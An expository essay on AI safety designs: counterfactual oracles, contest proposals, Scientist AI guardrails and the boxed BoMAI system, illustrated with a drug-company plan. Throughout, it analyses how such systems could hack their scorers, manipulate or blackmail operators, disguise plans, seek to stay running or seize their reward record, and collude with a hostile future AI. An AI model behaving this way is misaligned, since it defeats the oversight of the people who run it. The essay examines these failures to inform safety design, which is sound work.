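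One time in ten in this simulation, an erasure event replaced the counterfactual oracle's published prediction with 0. The oracle settled on 1, the average outcome in those rounds. This comparison isn't quite fair, because the counterfactual oracle only averaged past outcomes while the other searched for the best-scoring value. A third oracle used the same averaging, but on rounds where its predictions were published. In 69.3 percent of 1,000 runs it drifted to 4, a value that comes true when announced, and in the rest it got stuck at −5. Restricting the data to erasure events therefore made a difference even when the oracle only averaged past outcomes.

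### Which causal arrows the design removes

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) treats the two results of the random draw as separate modes. In read mode people see the answer and the reward is always zero. In reward mode nobody sees the answer and the oracle receives 1 for a correct answer or −1 for a wrong one. Each mode lacks one of the arrows that let an ordinary oracle profit from influence:

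| Situation | Answer → world | World → reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary oracle | present | present |
| Read mode | present | absent |
| Reward mode | absent | present |

In read mode the oracle can influence the world, but doing so doesn't increase its reward. In reward mode a more convenient world would increase its reward, but the oracle has no way to produce one, which the paper describes as an "intervention incentive" without the ability to act on it. Neither mode contains a control incentive as defined earlier, because that requires a complete chain from the answer through the world to the reward.

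Everitt and colleagues put the whole design into one diagram called a twin network, which contains two copies of the world with the same background conditions. People read the answer in the actual copy but not in the counterfactual copy:

answer → actual world

answer → reward ← counterfactual world

The oracle's reward depends on how its answer compares with the counterfactual world. In the diagram, no arrow runs from the actual world to the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence its readers. A design fault would appear in the diagram as an extra arrow, either from the answer to the counterfactual world or from the actual world to the reward.

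### Erasure inside a model

When erasure events really happen, people who ask a question sometimes get no answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) avoids this by confining erasure to the model the system uses for planning. The system learns how the real world behaves, then builds an altered version in which people always see a blank screen. It chooses the answer that best describes this altered world two time steps later and shows it to people on the real screen.

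This version has to predict what people do when they see a blank screen, but because it answers every question, it never collects data on that. Armstrong and O'Rourke's random erasure events supply the data. As a substitute, Holtman suggests using occasions when people received an answer to a different question that gave them no information about the present one. That might work for an oracle with varied customers, but it would work less well for one that the whole stock market consults every morning about the same shares.

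*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes something similar through the wording of the question. People ask how probable an event is on the assumption that someone deletes the output immediately. If that assumption contradicts the training data outright, its probability is zero and the conditional probability

P(event and deletion) / P(deletion)

becomes 0/0, so any answer would appear valid. Real erasure events keep the denominator at ε. The proposal also has a second copy of the system estimate whether showing people the first copy's answer would cause harm.

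### The design as ordinary machine learning

In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, the researcher Wei Dai describes the design as supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples that come with correct answers, called labels. In these terms, an erasure event means that the current question has become a training example. The label must come from a process that the oracle's answer can't affect. People may look at the question to produce the label, but the oracle's answer stays hidden until the scorer compares it with the label.

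Ordinary supervised learning also uses labels that don't depend on the system's answers. In the counterfactual design, training continues while people use the oracle, and a random draw selects the training questions only after the oracle has answered. Dai quotes an argument by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that this guarantees no noticeable difference between training questions and the rest, provided the oracle can't predict the draw. An oracle that answers well in training must then answer well in use. Continuous training also lets the oracle adjust when the world changes, although its answers could be poor, or even harmful, until it does.

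The reward formula assigns zero to sessions in which people read the answer. If a learning system treats those zeros as feedback, good and bad answers earn the same reward in nearly all of its experience, and it may learn slowly or learn the wrong lesson. Skipping the update in those sessions solves this, but it doesn't make erasure events more frequent. With ε = 0.01, collecting 500 scored answers takes about 50,000 questions.

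Even with independent labels, the trained system may not ignore its own influence. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) describes two ways a system could come to make predictions that shape their own outcomes without being trained to do so. It might search among possible predictions and choose the one with the highest expected score. Or it might learn from historical data alone and then generalise badly to a setting where it knows its predictions have effects. Random erasure reduces the second risk because questions from the new setting also become training examples, and a forecast that depends on being read to come true scores badly when nobody reads it.

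### When the answer can reach the scorer

Armstrong and O'Rourke's guarantee holds only if the oracle can't manipulate the automatic scorer. In the discussion of Dai's post, Alex Turner objected that this is a large assumption. The scorer is a physical machine in the same world as the oracle, so its result isn't truly independent of what the oracle does. He argued that relying on a scorer that is merely hard to hack has the same weakness as relying on a strong box to contain a dangerous system.

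Dai answered that simple precautions should help a lot. The oracle's answer could sit in a memory buffer with minimal processing until a short program computes its distance from the label. This setup leaves much less to exploit than a human reader, who can be persuaded. Another participant added that gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network in small steps to reduce its error, wouldn't optimise for hacking the scorer.

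Dai then noticed a difficulty that these precautions don't remove. Three kinds of trained system would behave identically as long as no tampering occurred:

- one that minimises the error the scorer reports, and would hack the scorer if it could;
- one that minimises the real distance between answer and label, and would change the label if it could;
- one that minimises that distance as if it had no influence on the label.

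The designers want only the third kind, which Dai called a "rather unnatural kind of agent". The erasure scores don't distinguish the three kinds, so the case for the design depends on the scorer being secure or on some further reason to expect the third.

The wait for F adds to the problem because the scorer has to stay secure throughout. That means a week for a one-week share forecast, but it might mean decades for a climate forecast. Dai also considers an oracle that expects a hostile government or AI system to control its reward by the time its answer is scored. Such an oracle could get the most reward by giving an answer that benefits its future controller. The answer would then affect the reward even though no ordinary reader had seen it.

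### When several oracles answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure event. Their company formula shows what goes wrong. Suppose the undisturbed profit is 6, each oracle has an erasure probability of 0.1, and people turn to a second oracle whenever they lose the first answer. The second oracle earns reward only when both answers are hidden, so its best answer is 6. The first oracle's scored sessions now usually include people reading that 6, which raises the profit to 7.8. Its best answer becomes

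0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 7.8 = 7.62.

With a third oracle in reserve, the first oracle's best answer rises to about 8.66. As more reserve oracles are added, that answer approaches 10.5, the self-consistent prediction that erasure was supposed to avoid. The first oracle still can't improve its own score by influencing its readers, but its answer no longer predicts what would happen without an oracle's influence.

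The same thing can happen when nobody breaks the rule. A participant in the discussion of Dai's post imagined several groups building their own counterfactual oracles for the stock market, each with its own random draw. When one group's answer is erased, the others' answers are still public and move prices. In the company example, suppose two such oracles answer together and their erasure events never coincide. Each learns from profits that the other's prediction has raised, so their answers *a* and *b* satisfy *a* = 4.2 + 0.6*b* and *b* = 4.2 + 0.6*a*, and both settle at 10.5. If both oracles came to predict a company's bankruptcy, each forecast could ruin the company when the other was erased, and both scorers would record a correct answer. A shared random draw would prevent this by erasing all the answers together, but it requires competitors to coordinate.

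Armstrong also describes a more speculative failure, in which a future AI system takes control before the oracle receives its reward. In an erasure event, that system could reward the oracle for an answer that would have led people to build the system sooner if they had read it. This bargain requires only one oracle, provided that such a system would arise anyway and would reward an answer nobody saw. If there are several oracles whose forecasts overlap in time, the bargain can repeat backwards in time, and each repetition can make the takeover happen earlier. Armstrong's proposed remedies include erasing together all answers due within a forecast's time span, and limiting forecasts to a few minutes ahead so that a hostile system would have little time to take over.

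Bengio and colleagues instead block feedback by training their predictor on a fixed dataset. People may then train a later predictor on a larger dataset that includes the effects of the first one's released predictions. Bengio and colleagues' safety guarantee covers a single predictor, and they leave open whether it still holds when several interact.

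## What a counterfactual oracle returns when asked for a plan

A counterfactual oracle earns its reward by predicting a quantity that a scorer can look up later, but a plan has no such quantity to look up. If the head of a drug company asks how to get a drug approved, and an erasure event hides the oracle's answer, the scorer has nothing to compare the answer with. To get a plan from the oracle, people have to turn the request into a question whose answer the scorer can check without anyone reading it.

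In *Contest*, Armstrong (2019) offered $1,000 for questions that would get useful work out of an oracle without adding to the risk. Entrants had to say how long each session would last and how the scorer would calculate the reward by the end of it. Many requests for advice failed on this point. One entrant wanted the oracle to list the questions people should ask it, and someone replied by asking how anyone could reward a list that nobody had seen.

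The entries that dealt with this problem had the oracle predict a plan that people would write, forecast the results of plans that people supply, or earn reward based on how well its own plan works.

### Predicting a plan that people would write

Suppose the head of the drug company commits, before asking, to have consultants write a plan without the oracle's help if an erasure event hides the answer. The scorer will then compare the oracle's answer with the consultants' plan, so the oracle does best by predicting that plan. In all other sessions, the company reads the prediction and saves the consultants' fee.

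Wei Dai entered a version of this idea in which the oracle would predict the posts that readers would rank highest over some future period on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. Dai expected the output to be safe because it would resemble what the researchers would have written anyway. Another entrant proposed committing to write, a week later, the most useful message to their past self, and asking the oracle to predict it. According to Armstrong's *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (2020), the best suggestions for counterfactual oracles used them to report what people would have achieved by doing the work themselves.

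The oracle's plan includes whatever resource-seeking its predicted authors would include. Of the three plans for the drug, A keeps to the present budget, B raises money and buys the supplier, and C also weakens the regulator. Suppose 70 of 100 consulting teams would propose A, 28 would propose B and 2 C. If the scorer uses the rule that rewards naming the most likely outcome, with *g*(*o*) = *o*², then naming A earns 0.49 on average, B about 0.08 and C 0.0004. The oracle therefore names A, even though C has the best chance of success.

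This protection weakens if people select among plans in the erased session. Suppose the company commits to commissioning 100 independent plans and keeping the one that its judges think most likely to succeed. The chance that at least one of them resembles C is

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87.

If the judges consider only the chance of approval, they will usually keep a plan like C, and the oracle will correctly predict that. Dai's entry has a mild form of this selection because the oracle is asked for the highest-ranked posts rather than typical ones.

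*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that a system trained on human text will absorb human goals, including self-preservation and power-seeking. Michael Cohen of the University of Oxford argues that no human has ever taken over the world and killed everyone, so a system that did so would be a very poor imitation of a human. This is a good argument against the most extreme plans, but it doesn't exclude plan C. Companies do lobby regulators and hire their staff, so an accurate prediction of what consultants would write will sometimes include such steps.

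Paul Christiano proposed a similar arrangement for systems that act. In Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, a system consults a person before, say, 0.001 percent of its actions, and otherwise does what it predicts the person would have told it to do. A system that makes a million decisions a day would need only ten consultations, so the person could spend hours on each, and a committee or even an electorate could fill the role. Christiano argues that with a strong predictor, every failure is either a wrong prediction or a mistake that would also have happened under human oversight. By that standard, buying the supplier would not count as a failure if the overseer would have approved it.

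Christiano also concedes that the arrangement doesn't remove any motive a system may have to evade its overseers. But in Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, he writes that the arrangement changed his mind about whether human judgement could be part of the definition of correct behaviour for a sophisticated system. He had doubted that it could, and had expected human judgement only to supply hints about a goal defined in some other way.

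All this assumes the oracle predicts people well. In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Dai suggests that an oracle unable to predict a person exactly might approximate them with a human-like agent that has different values. The plan could then contain steps that no consultant would have proposed. Erasure events would penalise such errors only if the errors occurred in a scored session.

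A plan predicted this way is also only about as good as its authors. One remedy is to predict what they would write after much longer thought. Another prize-winning entry lets the person in the erased session consult the oracle on smaller questions and combine the answers. A participant pointed out that every answer could then be an argument that convinces the person to repeat it, which would make the oracle's prediction perfect. The predicted author has now read an oracle's output, so answers can again affect the oracle's reward through their reader. Rewarding the oracle only when all the smaller answers are also erased would prevent this, but people would then have to do all the work by hand. With ten smaller questions under each question and three levels of them, they would have 1,110 extra questions to answer.

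### When the predicted author is a hostile AI

The oracle predicts the text that would be written in an erased session, and the writer may not be a person. Suppose a hostile AI gains control during such a session before the consultants finish, and writes the plan itself. An accurate oracle will predict that plan and show it to readers in an ordinary session, where the hostile AI doesn't yet exist. The plan might include instructions to buy computers and secretly run a certain program. These convergent steps would serve the hostile AI, and the oracle would gain only its usual score for accuracy.

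One participant in the contest noted that the hostile AI would do this only if it were willing to spend effort in its own world to gain control of another world, where the erasure event never happened. Whether it would be willing depends on how it makes decisions.

The chance that readers receive such a plan depends on how the oracle chooses its text. If it draws one text at random from its predictions, the risk is about the same as the chance that a hostile AI takes over during the forecast period. If it returns the single most likely text, the risk can be higher. Suppose that 90 out of 100 predicted texts come from people and all differ, while the other 10 are identical and come from a hostile AI. Each human text has a probability of 0.01 and the hostile text has 0.10, so the oracle returns the hostile one. The scoring rule that excluded plan C in the consultants' example fails here because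 the hostile AI can make itself easy to predict.

The participants suggested several defences:

- Dai would have the oracle predict a private forum used by one research team, which outsiders would find harder to reach.
- Another entrant would add noise to a summary of 100 predicted texts, so that changing one text alters the probability of any result by at most 1 percent. Ten hostile texts could then shift it by only about 10 percent. This works for a simple count, such as how many of the texts sound panicked, but it would scramble a plan that someone wanted to read.
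- After an erasure event in a forecast that reaches N days ahead, people could stop using all oracles for N days, with insurance to compensate customers. This would break the backward chain through overlapping forecasts, whose discovery earned $150 of the prize money, but a hostile message could still cross a single forecast period.

### Forecasting the result of each plan

People can also write the plans themselves and ask the oracle how each would turn out. For each of three plans, the head of the drug company asks how likely the drug is to be approved within five years if the company follows that plan. Under a proper scoring rule, the oracle gets its best expected score by reporting the true probabilities, so it answers 0.30 for A, 0.55 for B and 0.65 for C. The head of the company then picks C.

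Every forecast is accurate, and the oracle has no control incentive over the company or the regulator. The reader has taken over the step in Karnofsky's program that selects the highest-scoring action.

This division of labour helps if the reader looks at the plans as well as the numbers. Someone comparing three plans can see that C involves weakening a regulator, and may choose another plan even if its chance is 0.10 lower. But if software generates ten thousand plans and sorts them by forecast, the user will read only the top few, which were ranked by their numbers alone.

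Some contest entries proposed that people search in this way. In one, a political campaign asks the oracle to predict the transcript of a coming debate, uses the prediction to prepare its candidate, and repeats the process until the candidate consistently wins the predicted debate. In another, called "Superintelligent Agents", a committee asks what would happen after each of many possible next actions. It then asks the oracle to predict what the committee would recommend after seeing those forecasts, and carries out that recommendation. According to the entry, this would in effect build a kind of quantilizer, a system that picks at random from the best few percent of the options a trusted source would propose. The oracle is rewarded for each answer separately, but the committee and the oracle together can pursue a goal for as long as the committee keeps asking.

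The company could score the forecast for plan C only by carrying out plan C, including the campaign against the regulator, just as somebody must actually test Armstrong and O'Rourke's medical treatment after an erasure event. One contest entry, an assistant for online fraud, was designed to include this kind of real test. Its oracle predicts how a target would respond to a message, and after an erasure event the operators send the message to score the prediction.

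The company could choose a plan at random after each erasure event. With an erasure probability of 0.01 and three plans, each plan would get a trial about once every 300 rounds of questions, and each trial could last five years. In practice, the forecast for C would have to be based on what the oracle had learned from other plans. If the company refused ever to carry out C, it could still ask about C and get a forecast, but no erasure event would ever test that forecast.

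Unchecked forecasts can mislead a reader who searches many plans for the best one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that searching an overconfident model can turn up "false treasures", which look good in the model but don't exist in the world. Suppose 1,000 plans each have a true 0.30 chance of success, and the forecasts have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest forecast will then be about 0.46. Plans unlike anything people have tried will probably have larger forecast errors, which will make them more likely to rank first.

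The oracle can also compare plans. In Armstrong's example, a funder choosing among a million AI safety projects asks the oracle which team would most consistently beat the others. After an erasure event, the funder picks two teams at random, pays both for a year and sees which does better. The oracle's answer doesn't affect who gets the money in the scored sessions, so it can't raise its score by influencing the funder. If similar companies tried plans A, B and C in the same way, the oracle would name C. In a comparison between C and A, C alone would succeed with probability 0.65 × 0.70 = 0.455, and A alone with probability 0.30 × 0.35 = 0.105.

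### Scoring the plan by its result

Some entrants wanted to reward the oracle for what its plan achieves. One proposed having it draft a nuclear arms agreement and counting the countries that sign. Another proposed having it write a screenplay promoting longevity research and measuring box-office takings or the shift in public opinion. A third would ask a series of oracles for advice on building a better processor. If an erasure event occurred, engineers would build a processor from the advice gathered so far and measure its performance.

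To score a plan by its result, somebody has to carry it out during the erasure event. The plan then influences the world in exactly the sessions where the oracle can earn reward. For the drug company, the expected result given each answer *o* is

E[F | erasure, *o*] = 0.30 for A, 0.55 for B and 0.65 for C.

The safety proof no longer applies because it requires this value to be the same for every answer. If the reward is F itself, the oracle does best by answering C.

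The oracle now also has a control incentive, because it earns reward through its effect on the company and the regulator. If its answer stayed at C but the company fared as it would have under A, the expected reward would fall from 0.65 to 0.30. The oracle could earn more through a plan that leads people to record a success whatever happens, or to release the oracle and let it set its own reward. Output *e* from Armstrong and O'Rourke's simple model is again the best answer. Convergent steps can now appear in the plan because they help the company, because they raise the oracle's score, or both.

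The person who proposed the screenplay noticed part of this danger. In a later entry, they warned that the oracle might "sneak in subversive messages" and suggested that people write several screenplays and have an oracle rank them.

The processor entry includes a safeguard. Each oracle must choose from a short list of possible answers. After an erasure event, a random draw picks one item from that list, and the oracle earns the measured result only if its answer matches the draw. The answer changes nothing in the world. With 32 items on the list, the chance of a match is 1 in 32 whichever item the oracle names. The oracle therefore does best by naming the item that would produce the highest recorded result if people followed it, which is *e* if *e* is on the list.

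The entrant admitted that this version is no safer than Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, which must choose from a short list of answers people believe are safe. In both cases the protection comes from the list. A funder's list of research teams probably contains nothing like *e*, but a list of every possible thousand-word plan would almost certainly contain it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke say that the worst questions for a low-bandwidth oracle are those where it can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it. The oracle is then "not so much describing the outcome, but determining it". Asking for a plan and scoring it by its result comes close to this worst case, because a plan is meant to bring about its result. Another contest entry would have an oracle choose the course of action with the best consequences from a list that people wrote. A participant objected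 that if one of those actions would stop a hostile AI from taking over, the oracle would advise against it, since that AI could later give the oracle the highest possible reward.

### Plans from Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes an oracle-like design called Scientist AI. Its world model generates theories that explain the data, and its inference machine takes a question and a possible answer and returns the probability that the answer is correct. Since the output is a probability, the user has to supply the plan. The head of the drug company could enter plan C and ask how likely approval would be, and an accurate system would return 0.65. In a perfectly trained system, each well-defined question has only one correct probability, so the system can't slant its answer, even to discourage the company from choosing C by reporting less than 0.65.

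A user can also ask what an agent would do to reach a goal. The paper acknowledges that a user who repeatedly asks this, carries out the answers and feeds back the results has turned Scientist AI into an agent. The paper's proposed defence is the guardrail, a harm check that can withhold an answer.

The follow-up by Bengio and colleagues separates what people say from what is true. "A consultant recommended plan C" records what someone wrote, while "plan C would lead to approval" is a claim whose probability the predictor estimates. A user can ask about either without mistaking popular advice for effective advice. Unlike a counterfactual oracle, the predictor can also account for the effects of people reading its forecast. If several different forecasts would each come true if published, a separate program chooses among them using rules that people can inspect.

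Bengio and colleagues call this program the scaffold, and they assign to it any agency the whole system needs, including the creative work of proposing ideas. The scaffold also applies the guardrail. Let *p* be the probability of a specified harmful event if the system releases an answer, and *q* the probability if it stays silent. The system withholds the answer when

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) − ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)) > α,

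where α is a threshold that the designers set. Suppose *q* is 0.02, releasing a favourable forecast for plan B raises the probability to 0.03, and releasing one for plan C raises it to 0.10. The left-hand side is then about 0.42 for B and 1.69 for C. With α = 1, the company receives the forecast for B but not the one for C, so it can still learn that raising money and buying its supplier would improve its chances.

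The result depends on which event the designers count as harmful. Bengio and colleagues leave that choice open as a difficult question of values. They add that a definition that withstood strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. If the designers specify mass casualties, a weaker drug regulator in one country may hardly change the odds of that event, in which case the guardrail will also release the forecast for C.

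## Episodic rewards and the plan an operator carries out of the room

A counterfactual oracle earns reward only when nobody reads its answer, which makes plans hard to score. With episodic rewards, a person can read and judge the plan, as long as the score is final before the plan can affect the outside world. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, turn this idea into a design called Boxed Myopic AI (BoMAI) and prove two main theorems about it.

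### The sealed room

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with one door. At each step it prints a text of limited length, and a human operator inside the room types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The operator scores the answers and may later act on them. When the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends and every remaining step gets a reward of 0. The door opens only after that. If nobody presses the button, the episode ends at a time limit.

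The room has to stop every signal, including any the computer might send through the operator's body. Cohen describes a design in the discussion under his post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019): a glass cell surrounded by two vacuum layers and two concrete shells. The operator types by blocking laser beams, and a rise in pressure in either vacuum sets off explosives.

In episode *i*, which has *m* steps, BoMAI chooses its outputs to maximise

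E[r(i, 0) + r(i, 1) + … + r(i, m − 1)],

where r(i, j) is the reward at step *j*. It calculates the expectation with whichever model of the world it currently considers most probable. Rewards from later episodes don't appear in the sum. Within an episode, however, BoMAI plans ahead and will accept a low reward at step 1 for higher ones later, unlike a system that credits each step only with its own immediate approval.

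Cohen and colleagues argue in four steps that power outside the room is useless to such a system:

1. BoMAI chooses its outputs only to maximise reward in the current episode.
2. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, which ends the episode.
3. By then the operator has already given all the rewards for that episode.
4. Affecting the outside world in any particular way therefore doesn't help BoMAI earn reward.

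The argument is that BoMAI's text can still change the outside world, but the change comes too late to affect its reward.

### What the theorems establish

The first main theorem is about performance. In some episodes a human mentor, who is a different person from the operator, chooses what to print, and BoMAI learns from the results. The chance of such an episode is proportional to how much BoMAI expects to learn from it, up to a maximum of 1, and it shrinks towards zero over time. Write V_B for BoMAI's expected reward in an episode and V_h for the reward the mentor would expect. The theorem states that, with probability 1,

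lim inf (V_B − V_h) ≥ 0

as the number of episodes grows. In other words, BoMAI eventually earns at least as much as the mentor, give or take a margin as small as one likes. Cohen and colleagues call this human-level intelligence and expect the real system to do far better. For plans, the theorem guarantees ratings at least as high as the mentor's plans would get, but it doesn't cover how well the plans work.

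The theorem assumes that BoMAI gives some initial probability to the true model of the world and to the mentor's true way of choosing. To satisfy this assumption, BoMAI has to consider an enormous set of models, some of which simulate the whole world, so nobody could run it. Its designers offer it as a theoretical model for later, practical systems.

The safety theorem deals with a gap in the four-step argument. BoMAI acts on its learned model of the world, and that model could be wrong about where rewards come from. In one model, the reward might be the number the operator types, and in another, the number stored in the computer's memory. Both make the same predictions unless someone has tampered with the memory. But under the second model, BoMAI could gain by persuading the operator to leave and then start a process that changes the stored number. In a plan for the drug company, this could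 be a step that sends a technician to service the machine.

To rule out such models, the design penalises memory. A model may use unlimited memory to work out what happens between episodes but only a limited amount, ℓ cells, during one. Its initial probability is proportional to β^ℓ, with β between 0 and 1. If β is 0.1, ten extra cells make a model ten billion times less probable initially, other things being equal. This favours models that treat the outside world as frozen while the door is shut. The theorem also needs the space-requirements assumption, under which any sufficiently accurate model needs more memory than the true model if it lets outside events caused by BoMAI's outputs affect the current episode's reward.

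The proof assumes that an accurate model needs more memory than the true model if it gives BoMAI a reason to influence the outside world. With a small enough β, BoMAI's preferred model will probably end up using no more memory than the true one. The preferred model's predictions about the actions BoMAI actually takes also become as accurate as required. So as β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI permanently settles on models that give it no reason to influence the outside world approaches 1.

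There is little evidence for the assumption so far. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) took the smallest neural network that had scored above the median on each of ten simulated control tasks, and compared its width with the number of variables describing the task. Larger tasks generally went with wider networks, but the networks for two 24-variable tasks had widths of 400 and 1,600. They found no existing data on the assumption itself, which is about adding an outside world to a model of a room.

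The result is also limited because it holds only "eventually". Paul Christiano remarked in the discussion that, if nothing goes irreversibly wrong first, safety in the limit is easier to obtain than the post suggests. Cohen and colleagues give only an informal argument about the early period. They expect BoMAI to learn that an open door means no more reward well before it knows enough about the outside world to plan anything elaborate there.

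### What "unambitious" covers

Cohen at first called the system "benign", but changed the word to "unambitious" after Wei Dai objected that such a system would still hack the operator's mind to get the maximum reward if it could. Power outside the room doesn't help an unambitious system earn its current reward, but power inside the room can, including influence over the operator.

Another participant inferred from this that BoMAI will solve only problems that are easier than manipulating the operator, and will otherwise manipulate the operator. Cohen agreed with the reasoning but expected manipulation to be difficult. He suggested adding a second person who watches the operator and can set the episode's rewards to zero. Dai thought it more than 90 percent likely that, with enough long exchanges, hypnosis or something similar would be the best way to earn reward. He was especially worried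 that BoMAI might talk the operator into a world view that justified generous rewards, and that the operator might then spread this view to other people.

Cohen and colleagues consider blackmail, in which BoMAI threatens to cause damage outside the room unless it gets a high reward. They answer that BoMAI could carry out the threat only through the operator, who can defeat it by doing nothing after leaving. This answer is reasonable if the operator came to test the system, but the head of a drug company who came for a plan to carry out could do nothing only by giving up the plan.

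### The plan leaves the room

Suppose the head of the drug company enters the room and asks for a plan to get the drug approved within five years. BoMAI prints plan B, to raise money and buy the supplier. She gives BoMAI a high reward, opens the door and buys the supplier the following month. Every condition of the safety theorem can hold throughout. BoMAI gains nothing from the purchase, but the company controls an ingredient that its competitors need.

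In reply to Dai, Cohen wrote that nobody can rule out side effects of what happens inside the room, because "these side effects are the only reason it's useful". He doubted that they would include a catastrophe, because extreme results are unlikely unless something selects for them, and BoMAI's reward doesn't select for anything outside the room.

This reply is stronger against accidental harm, such as a world view that happens to spread, than against resource acquisition in a plan. The head of the company asked for a change in the outside world and rates each plan by how well she thinks it would produce that change. Her ratings therefore select for outside effects, even though BoMAI's reward doesn't depend on whether those effects occur.

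A commenter in the same discussion made the related point that Omohundro's drives reappear "on the level of the system's owners", who compete with other owners and so have strong reasons to gather power and take risks. Cohen answered that BoMAI doesn't add to that pressure. He is right about the motives of the system and its owners, but a competent plan can still help the owners act on motives they already have.

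The same commenter feared that advice could look good but turn out badly. For example, wind farms might kill birds and let pests multiply after the episode had ended, when BoMAI could no longer correct its advice.

### Answers that look good to a human

Christiano's main objection is that BoMAI gives "answers that look good to a human" when people need answers that are good. He thinks someone who relied on it would soon be left behind if others had AI advisers with fewer restrictions. Cohen and colleagues accept the premise. They write that BoMAI has an incentive to be convincing, and that its answers will be correct only to the extent that the operator can recognise correctness.

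Dai gave a case in which the reward favours a wrong answer. An operator describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If the correct answer is yes and BoMAI gives it, the operator leaves for hospital and the reward for every remaining step is zero. In an episode of 20 steps, a truthful "yes" at the first step can earn at most 1, while a reassuring "no" followed by pleasant conversation can earn up to 20. The same incentive would discourage BoMAI from printing a plan that begins "leave now and sign with the supplier before it closes tonight".

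Cohen replied that BoMAI can only do tasks that an operator can turn into a reward without leaving the room. "Give an answer that sounds plausible to the operator" is such a task, but "give the true answer to a difficult question" is not. Dai later suggested letting the operator enter one total reward at any point in the episode, which would leave BoMAI no reason to keep the operator in the room. Cohen agreed that this would work, but it doesn't help an operator who can't tell whether the answer is right.

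Cohen first suggests handling that problem by repeating the process. An eminent cancer researcher would go in, ask BoMAI for a research proposal, and then test it outside. If it failed, the researcher would return with more knowledge and be harder to fool. Between tests, operators could also ask BoMAI for the best argument against its last proposal. Cohen thinks people could keep adjusting the arrangement until it worked, because a bad answer isn't catastrophic.

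Dai had two objections. First, the argument against a proposal is also meant to convince, so someone has to ask for a reply to it, then for a reply to that reply, and the number of questions grows exponentially. Second, operators who change the design after each case of manipulation are more likely to encounter a catastrophic case than operators who abandon the design after the first one.

Cohen and colleagues propose a version in which two AI systems in the room argue over a yes-or-no question. One earns reward if the operator decides yes and the other if the operator decides no, and both lose if the door opens early. This is meant to make false arguments harder to sustain, because a capable opponent is looking for their flaws. Dai pointed out that a system about to lose could claim that its opponent was manipulating the operator, who then couldn't safely read the opponent's defence.

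### Rewarding answers that improve predictions

Cohen's original idea was to reward BoMAI when its answer makes the operator better at predicting. The operator reads the answer, receives a randomly chosen prediction task, and states a probability before leaving. Somebody later checks what happened. In the version that Cohen and colleagues describe, BoMAI seeks the highest expected value of

ln(*p*) if the event happens, or ln(1 − *p*) if it doesn't,

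where *p* is the operator's stated probability. An operator who can't judge an answer directly can still make a better or worse prediction after reading it, so this reward measures something closer to truth than approval does.

This is a proper scoring rule, so BoMAI's expected score is highest when the operator states the true chance. For plan A, moving the operator's stated chance from 0.50 to the true 0.30 raises the expected score from −0.69 to about −0.61.

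BoMAI is designed to predict the record of outcomes as something its outputs can't affect. It therefore has nothing to gain by influencing events outside the room, even though the outcome of the task becomes known only after the door has opened. This protection depends on how BoMAI models the record, because the operator's later actions could still change the real outcomes.

Cohen himself had doubts about the proposal. When asked for approaches to curing cancer, the system might teach economics instead if that would improve the operator's predictions more. Choosing prediction tasks related to the question would reduce this problem. Under a simple scoring rule, the system might also tell the operator to predict that every treatment will fail, since most do.

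For the drug company, related tasks would be to predict how each of the three plans would turn out. This answers much of Christiano's objection, because the head of the company would leave knowing which plans work. But as with a counterfactual oracle's forecasts, she would also learn that plan C, which weakens the regulator, has the best chance of working.

### When the episode closes

We can compare two versions of the drug company's question that differ only in when the episode ends. In the first version, the head of the company rates the plan before opening the door. Suppose the reward she gives equals her estimate of the plan's chance of success, minus 0.20 if she notices that it interferes with the regulator. If the text openly states what plan C involves, the rewards are 0.30 for A, 0.55 for B and 0.45 for C, so BoMAI prints B. But if BoMAI could describe the campaign as "regular technical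 dialogue" and the hiring of reviewers as "strengthening our advisory board", she might not notice the interference. The reward for C would then be 0.65, and BoMAI would print C in those words. A worthless plan would earn an even higher reward if it persuaded her that it had a 0.95 chance of success.

The test for a control incentive shows that, in this version, BoMAI has one over the operator's opinion but not over the regulator. If plan C keeps its disguised text but the regulator remains as strong as it would be under plan A, the reward is still 0.65, because the operator typed it before anyone approached the regulator. If the text stays the same but the operator has the opinion she would have formed after reading plan A, the reward falls to 0.30.

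In the second version, she opens the door without ending the episode, carries out the plan, and enters a reward of 1 five years later if the drug has been approved. A persuasive but worthless plan now earns little, so this version meets Christiano's objection. But the second step of the four-step argument is now false, because BoMAI can affect the outside world while it is still earning reward. As with a counterfactual oracle scored by its plan's result, the answer can now affect the reward through the company, the supplier and the regulator.

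The five-year wait also gives BoMAI reasons to stay in operation. Suppose it could raise the chance of approval from 0.65 to 0.75 by revising the plan in year three. Being switched off before then would lower its expected reward by 0.10, so it gains from including a step that tells the company to keep it running and supplied with data. It would gain even more from a step that gave it control over the record of its reward. Cohen and colleagues write that, without the sealed room, even the version that rewards good predictions would have an incentive to gain power and replace the operator with a better predictor.

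| Possible reason for a step in the plan | Rated in the room | Open until the results are in |
|---|---|---|
| It makes the operator think well of the plan | yes | only if this helps the result or the recorded reward |
| It changes the company, supplier or regulator in a way that raises BoMAI's reward | no | yes |
| It keeps BoMAI running after the operator leaves | no | yes |
| It lets BoMAI alter its reward after the operator leaves | no, if the safety theorem's assumptions hold | yes |
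| It helps get the drug approved | yes, if the operator recognises this and values it | yes |

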